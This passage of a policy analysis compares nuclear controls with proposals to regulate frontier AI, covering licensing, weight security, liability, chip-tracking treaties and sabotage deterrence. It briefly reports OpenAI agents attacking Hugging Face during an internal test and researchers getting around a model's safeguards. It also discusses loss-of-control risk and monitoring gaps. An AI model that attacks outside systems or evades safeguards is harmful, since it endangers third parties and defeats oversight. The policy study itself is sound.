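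The scheme would not cover the Pentagon's dispute. Refusing a contract term would not count as a finding about security, safeguards or honesty, so it would trigger no further duty. The department could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Judge Lin said it was free to do.

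## What would a nuclear-tier classification change in domestic law?

If Congress wanted to treat some AI models like nuclear weapons, it could copy either of two very different systems from American nuclear law. The government owns every warhead and keeps the designs secret, while private companies own most power reactors and run them under licence. Proposals for AI borrow from both systems, and the burden on users and researchers depends heavily on which parts they borrow.

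### How the United States controls nuclear technology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a state monopoly. With narrow exceptions, only the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, could own fissile material or the plants that produced it. Private companies could take part only as government contractors.

Congress partly ended the monopoly eight years later because it wanted a nuclear power industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence. The government kept control of weapons, and it owned the fuel until 1964. The commission also declassified much of its reactor research because engineers needed it to design and sell reactors.

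Both acts protect secrets through a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Other information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born classified". The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it. In principle, a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be Restricted Data.

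People who work with Restricted Data need a security clearance, and the 1946 act required the FBI to investigate their character, associations and loyalty. Companies that hold bomb-grade material have to measure it, record its movements and regularly check the stock against the records. This accounting is useful but imperfect. In 1965 auditors could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a plant in Pennsylvania, and historians still disagree about where it went.

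The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and manufacturers would not go ahead without protection from larger claims, so Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million. A government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident would cause about $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the limit. Reactor owners now carry $500 million of insurance at each site and would all contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which raises the limit to about $16 billion.

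### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government used the law on Restricted Data to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* and said that all his sources were unclassified. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) barred the magazine from printing the technical parts.

American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different, partly because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build. But he thought it might help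 a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner.

He then described a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that damage could later be repaired, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

Government lawyers could easily apply the same reasoning to AI. Warren's concern about saving a country time is close to what AI researchers call uplift. But he never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. Without such an estimate, his reasoning could justify suppressing almost anything conceivably linked to a large enough disaster, possibly including a paper on training models more efficiently.

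The secret came out within months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government abandoned the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it in October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court has decided whether the government can forbid people to publish secrets they worked out for themselves.

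### State ownership

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues for something close to the 1946 monopoly. He writes that no company may own a nuclear weapon because some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to market competition, and that AI poses such a risk by its builders' own account. He doesn't expect companies or governments to hold back voluntarily, because each fears a less careful rival. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish.

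The purchase would do little about the race he describes, since OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on. It would also be expensive, as Anthropic is valued at almost $2 trillion, roughly nine times the EU's annual budget. In June the American government barred foreigners from even using two of Anthropic's models, so it would be unlikely to let a foreign power buy the company.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the American public to take over the whole industry. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), rules out rescuing the owners and proposes in its subheading to give them "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, so nationalization would probably cost trillions of dollars. Ackerman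 also worries about how deeply these companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but seizing them would give that state the models outright and leave no outside company able to refuse its requests.

One clear benefit of public ownership is that nobody would need to release a model early to please investors. But unlike warheads, AI models are tools that many people use at work every day. If the government withdrew the most capable models from public use, those people would lose access to them and independent researchers could no longer test them. If it kept selling access, it would face the same misuse problem that companies face now.

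### Licensing and Amodei's plan

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan that is closer to the 1954 act, though he modelled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The plan would require outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and promptly report safety incidents in these four areas.

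A licence of this kind is practical because few companies train models on that scale, and testers can examine a model before its public release. It would work less well once the weights were public, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, whereas an airliner normally keeps its certified design. The blocking power Amodei proposes applies to deployment, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because they were running in an internal test.

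Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Private testers who depend on AI companies for their income could have a similar conflict of interest.

For users, the main drawback would be delay. The government took about four years to license the newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whereas Anthropic released major models in July, September and November 2026. Even with a 60-day review, a model would often reach the public when its successor was nearly ready. That delay might be justified for a model that could help make a pathogen, but not for one that is only slightly better at making spreadsheets.

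Licensing could also continue after release. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) borrows from the American rules on reactors, aircraft and dangerous biology. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case" that broke its claim of safety into specific claims with evidence, for example that the model cannot help an ordinary programmer find and exploit security flaws. If any event weakened a claim, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to improve its security.

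This would catch near misses, which a rule based on deaths or damage would not. Ortega focuses on publicly released models, though he notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. The events of July are a strong reason to require companies to do so.

### What would move Amodei to stricter rules

Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and medicines are the best comparison for current AI. He would consider tougher rules if the most powerful systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", by which he means "a threat to humanity rather than ‘just’ a threat to public safety". He states no other condition, such as a test score, amount of compute, number of deaths or date. In a footnote he gives severe biological risk as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe might be much worse than one caused by a cyberattack.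 He says only that more aggressive measures "may" be needed in such a case, and does not describe them.

Daalder overstates his case when he cites Amodei as calling AI comparable to a nuclear weapon. In June, Amodei described a danger that might arrive "relatively soon", and he argued against designing rules for it yet because rules written too early would target the wrong risks. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping its own policy flexible.

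This is a better reason to leave the measures open than to leave the trigger open. Without an agreed trigger, Congress would probably have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to impose the stricter rules, with advice from companies that would lose money if it did. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is an obvious candidate for the trigger. But its benchmark for harm is a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which would not threaten humanity's survival, so CB-2 would set off the stricter rules earlier than Amodei's wording seems to require.

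### Secrecy of research

An AI version of Restricted Data would have to define what is secret, which is much harder for AI than for bombs. A law covering all data on the design of frontier models would include university textbooks, and the methods that produce a dangerous model also produce translation software. Chinese laboratories publish many of the same methods, so American researchers would often be the only people forbidden to discuss them.

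A narrower rule could still be useful, because few people outside a laboratory need its model weights, the detailed results of testing its models for biological weapons risks, or an unpatched way around its safeguards. But "born secret" would be a bad rule even for these. Under that rule, the Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June would have created a state secret by finding it, and might have needed permission to warn other developers with the same weakness.

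The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a less restrictive precedent. It lets the government keep a particular patent application secret, but officials have to identify the invention first, and the inventor can claim compensation. In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists suggested an even milder approach, an out-of-court settlement. It also predicted similar disputes over other technologies such as recombinant DNA, an example close to today's concerns about AI and biology.

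The First Amendment would probably limit any of these rules. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption software that the amendment protects computer source code. Nobody knows whether courts would extend that protection to model weights. People read and discuss source code, but no human can interpret the trillion numbers in a weights file, so the file seems more like a machine than a piece of writing.

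### Protecting weights and vetting staff

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harms of government secrecy, wants more secrecy for advanced AI. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would face almost none. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to evaluate the models' safety, disclose more and keep the weights secret. For the highest-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and vet staff for security clearance.

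Arnold worries most about Chinese espionage. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the electricity its hardware uses. These are good reasons to improve security. However, his criteria for the top tier include "strategic planning capabilities" and "goal preservation under adversarial conditions", which would need precise tests before anyone could enforce them.

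Nuclear material accounting can't be applied directly to AI models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Security staff can instead monitor and limit the data leaving a building. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would be 8 trillion bits, which would take a little over two hours to send out at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it would take 93 days, giving staff much longer to notice. The limit is harder to apply to machines that serve customers, because a thief could try to hide the weights among millions of ordinary answers. It also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive.

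Apart from raising prices, security of this kind would harm users relatively little, but it would harm researchers more. Arnold himself says that secure data centres take years to build. Many of the people who develop AI in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a full security clearance, so a strict rule could drive some of them to work for competitors abroad. Requiring clearance only for staff who can copy the weights or change the security systems would avoid much of this harm.

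### Liability

The Price-Anderson Act's limit on nuclear liability, about $16 billion, is far too small for the attacks that lead people to call AI nuclear-tier. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that figure, $16 billion would cover around 1,200 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $13 trillion. No company or insurer could pay that, so liability cannot replace measures that prevent such attacks.

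Some parts of the nuclear system would still be worth copying. The law could require developers to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which would give them a reason to monitor each other's safety. After a major nuclear accident, victims can claim compensation without proving negligence. This rule is harder to apply to AI, because an attacker might use two models, a textbook and an accomplice, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that publishes its model's weights might also struggle to get insurance.

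There is less reason to copy the liability cap for AI. Congress offered it because companies would not build reactors without it, whereas AI companies have already built their products. Bills from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and from Representative Lori Trahan would make suits easier by letting victims of AI hacking sue the companies responsible, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

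Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that AI companies are seeking government involvement partly to escape such suits. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) quotes him as predicting that many of his clients will sue the AI companies unless the state nationalises them. The article notes that neither Amodei nor Sam Altman has called for nationalisation, so this is speculation about their motives. Still, any public takeover could leave taxpayers paying for harm that private companies caused.

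### The rules in force

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which officials could examine frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

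The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed it on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

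Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise, which a nuclear reactor operator cannot do. The accord does cover models during training, which Amodei's power to block a release would not.

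Even this modest cooperation carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute could require the same standards without leaving competitors to agree on them in private.

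The binding rules come from the states. Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring safety audits. California passed laws in the autumn creating a process for validating AI auditors. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes.

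The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced in July, it would also have stopped states from adding their own duties in several areas. Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could veto what they pass.

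| Proposal or rule | What triggers it | Strongest power over a developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daalder | AI's potential to destroy humanity | Public ownership | Proposal |
| Arnold's top tier | Abilities such as autonomous decision-making | Control of data centres, secrets and staff | Proposal |
| Amodei's June plan | Compute for testing, and unacceptable risk for blocking | Blocking or reversing a release | Proposal |
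| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, and imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Suspending development, release or internal use | Bill |
| White House accord | A company's signature | None | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Compulsory safety plans and incident reports | Law |

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is broader than anything in Amodei's plan, because it covers models that are never released outside the laboratory. Both are far weaker than the controls on nuclear warheads, since a developer could still own its models, publish most of its research and hire whomever it wanted.

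### The danger of political abuse

An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish the company that made it. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a disagreement over a contract quickly became a finding about national security. The case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is an earlier warning. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance after a hearing that focused on his communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

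In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but not to reject them all. People made the same argument about atomic energy, and few now think Congress should have left it to the market.

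Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes both public ownership and approval before release. He told CNBC in September that the government should enforce existing law when a product causes harm, and that he did not know what regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. A duty to monitor every run in which a model uses tools might well have helped, since OpenAI had not been monitoring them all. Enforcing the law afterwards is also a poor answer to an attack that kills a million people. Michael suspects that some people are spreading fear to benefit established companies, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. A high compute threshold would reduce that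 problem by exempting small companies, but new competitors would eventually cross the threshold.

The best reply to the fear of abuse is that leaving the power with companies also concentrates it. Michael himself warned against giving a few AI executives too much influence. Amodei fears that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. His plan would limit the blocking power to four dangers, require an outside assessment and include protections against favouritism, though he does not specify those protections in the essay.

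Congress could separate AI regulation from AI promotion, as it did with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and critics complained that it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy, would be an unsuitable regulator because its purpose is to keep America in the lead. One of its four heads is Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

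Courts could provide another check, but only if companies could see the case against them. When *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift his injunction, his opinion was classified, and the magazine's editors could not get permission to read it. An AI developer could face the same problem if the government blocked its model because of secret tests. A licensing law would therefore need to guarantee that the developer's lawyers, and at least some of its engineers, could examine the evidence and challenge it before a judge.

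## What would a nuclear-tier classification change between states?

An American licensing law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Governments that treated AI as a nuclear-tier threat would therefore need an agreement with each other, or a way to restrain rivals without one. They could borrow from three existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which differ greatly in how compliance is checked.

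### Three treaties and their inspections

The NPT took effect in 1970, about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons were built. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts those years as the time it took to negotiate the treaty and put it into practice. Under it, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disarm eventually, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

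IAEA safeguards work like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and each plant keeps accounts of what it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors weigh and measure the material to check the accounts, and leave seals and cameras between visits. They mainly look for a missing "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

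Even this audit has gaps. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a planned output of about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An audit also can't find undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, and most members have accepted it.

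Chemical weapons are harder to count because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use such as industry or medicine. It also places the most worrying chemicals on lists with different levels of control. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes sarin. Armies used phosgene, a choking gas, in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. It is on the loosest list, and a plant has to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year.

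Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared plants, and until 2023 they also watched members destroy their declared weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. No member is known to have done so, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return. Members can still cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that it used sarin again in 2017.

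The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports, which many never send, and they can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not officially acknowledge the real cause until 1992.

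| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Very little, because germs multiply |
| What they could see | Reactors and enrichment plants | Chemical plants and stores of shells | Laboratories and vaccine plants with ordinary equipment |
| Overlap with peaceful work | Small for bomb-grade material | Large | Almost complete |
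| Routine check | Audits, seals and cameras | Declarations and visits | None |
| Response to suspicion | Extra access, then referral to the Security Council | Challenge inspection | Complaint to the Security Council |

The strength of each system mostly follows from the first two rows, but politics also influenced the biological treaty. The United States had already renounced biological weapons and saw little military value in them, so it accepted a treaty without the inspections that Moscow opposed. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but Washington rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. For example, inspectors at a vaccine plant may learn a lot about the vaccine but almost nothing about a weapon. AI companies could object to data centre inspections for the same reason.

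### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first proposal for controlling nuclear technology went much further than inspection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running.

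Soviet leaders objected to that order. They would have had to stop their own bomb project and admit foreign inspectors, whom they regarded as spies, while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. Even after the United States destroyed its last bomb, it would have been the only one of the two countries that knew how to build another. The Soviet Union also expected Western governments to outvote it in the new authority, so it refused to give up its veto. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban and destroy existing bombs before they settled the details of inspection. Each country's plan required the other to take the first risk. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

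The country that is ahead in AI would face the same difficulty. A freeze at today's level would lock in the American lead, and an agreement to share the most advanced work would end it. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A president who holds this view is unlikely to hand his country's best laboratories to an international authority.

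### Counting chips instead of uranium

A more modest plan would leave the laboratories where they are and track their chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, but the same methods could support a treaty between great powers.

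Under the proposed scheme, a company that sold high-end chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed worn-out chips. Inspectors would search satellite images for undeclared data centres.

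Chips could also help report their own location. A computer at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. Replies to several computers would show which country the chip was in.

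In some ways chips are easier to audit than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so a state could not blame missing chips on measuring error. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site's list were missing, an inspector who checked 59 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could also compare every country's declarations with the total in the factories' sales records.

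It is difficult to decide how many missing chips would matter. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 floating-point operations to train, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training project might achieve 40 per cent of that. Each chip would then do about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so training would take 2.9 million chip-days. That could mean 32,000 chips for 90 days or 7,900 chips for a year.

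The table shows how this "significant quantity" shrinks if better methods halve the compute needed for the same ability every year. That rate is only an illustration, but the compute needed is undoubtedly falling.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day project | Chips for a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
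| 5 | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 250 |

A chip treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity in five years. Each cut would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary companies under the treaty and make secret sites harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is plausible for a site with 32,000 chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts, but a thousand chips would draw less than 2 megawatts and could sit in a warehouse.

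Hendrycks and colleagues reply that compute is still the best available guide to ability, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the two. But their graph covers a roughly thousandfold range of training compute, and even a strong trend over so wide a range allows large exceptions such as DeepSeek-V3.

Stolen weights weaken the plan much more than cheaper training does. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A thief could therefore run a copy on eight chips, even if the developer had needed 32,000 to train it, and no inspectorate could track every group of eight. Publishing the weights lets anyone with such a server do the same, and it is legal in most countries. McNamara thinks governments can track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium,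 but he also warns that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once somebody has invented them.

A chip's location is also a poor guide to who is using it. Companies rent distant chips every day, whereas nobody can remotely enrich uranium in another country's centrifuges. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

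### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where the chips are can't tell from that whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The inspector would need evidence about what the chips are running, but a developer would want to keep its methods and its customers' data secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips, without revealing confidential information about them. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including programmes that protect whistleblowers. Because the methods are largely independent, a government that defeated the chips' own security would still have to fool a separate device and keep its engineers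 quiet. But much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to break it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more speculative method, in which an AI system would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. The two sides could erase the AI inspector after each visit so that it couldn't carry away trade secrets, as a human inspector could. They would first have to agree that neither had tampered with it, which may be as hard as the original problem.

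A treaty limiting the largest training projects looks feasible within some years but not immediately. Governments could begin by declaring large data centres and allowing visits to count chips, since both steps need little new technology. They could add checks on what the chips are used for as verification equipment improves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a great power that sees a rival close to superintelligence to try to disable the project before it is finished, rather than wait for a treaty. They argue that if the rival keeps control of its AI, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Each power knows its rivals would do this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it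 already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

The threat would rise in steps:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and get into its staff's devices and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal the weights, spoil training or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power stations.
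5. The conflict spreads to many data centres, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to bury the centres too deep to attack. That last idea is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them spare data centres that serve only consumers.

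The threat works only if a rival can detect the bid in time. Bomb tests and missile launches are hard to miss, but a project to build superintelligence might look like any other large training project until a late stage. The decisive advance might also be a better method, which would require no new building that a satellite could photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to reveal these projects, because AI companies' security is so weak that one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software would expose most of them. Security may be that weak today, but a company working on something this important would have a strong reason to improve it.

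Nobody has said at what point MAIM would be triggered, either. A nuclear attack is an obvious trigger for mutual destruction, but MAIM would be triggered by a project that a rival considers destabilising, and laboratories approach that point gradually as they hand more research to AI. If a government watched 50 large training projects a year and had a 2 per cent chance of mistaking any one of them for a bid for dominance, it would make at least one such mistake in about 64 per cent of years.

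A mistake could be disastrous because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without fear of nuclear retaliation, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's own territory. Secret sabotage lowers the risk of nuclear retaliation but also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong by itself, which gives a saboteur cover. But a threat has to be visible to deter anyone, and a developer who blames a bug will fix it and carry on.

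MAIM is more persuasive as a warning than as a plan. A government that announced a race for permanent dominance would give its rivals a strong motive for sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues make that point well against proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AI. But that motive does not guarantee a stable peace. The parts of their plan that would do most for stability, such as agreed limits and inspections, most resemble a treaty.

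### Norms, narrow rules and suppliers

McNamara suggests starting smaller, with narrow military uses of AI such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing. He credits part of the NPT's success to stigma, since a government that considers building a bomb outside the treaty faces disgrace as well as penalties, but AI as a whole is too broad for a single stigma. Existing sector regulators, like those in aviation, could handle other narrow rules. For example, all companies that make DNA to order could be required to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, whichever AI model the customer had consulted.

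He also revives a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power takes a small voluntary step and keeps inviting others to match it. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others also held back. Within two months, the superpowers and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could detect the other's explosions from abroad, which helped. A similar promise about AI, such as having outsiders test every model before its developer uses it internally, would be much harder to confirm. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first because it cares less about military advantage. But its rivals would lose nothing from a European promise and might not change what they do.

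A coalition of suppliers could act without China's consent, because the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands control most of what a company needs to make the best chips. The nuclear precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear material and equipment. Since 1992, they have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Chip suppliers could similarly sell only to buyers who open their data centres to inspection.

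This would be quicker than a treaty and would give buyers a reason to cooperate. But it would not restrain the suppliers, which include the country with the most advanced laboratories. It would also become less effective as the excluded country learns to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence while it tried to build its own industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. A coalition that uses its control of the chip supply to slow China will find it harder to get China to cooperate on safety, so the two aims need separating.

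### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have begun with talks. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the aim was a "protocol" for matters such as keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, with Bessent leading the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one.

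After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". Neither mentions limits, inspections or penalties.

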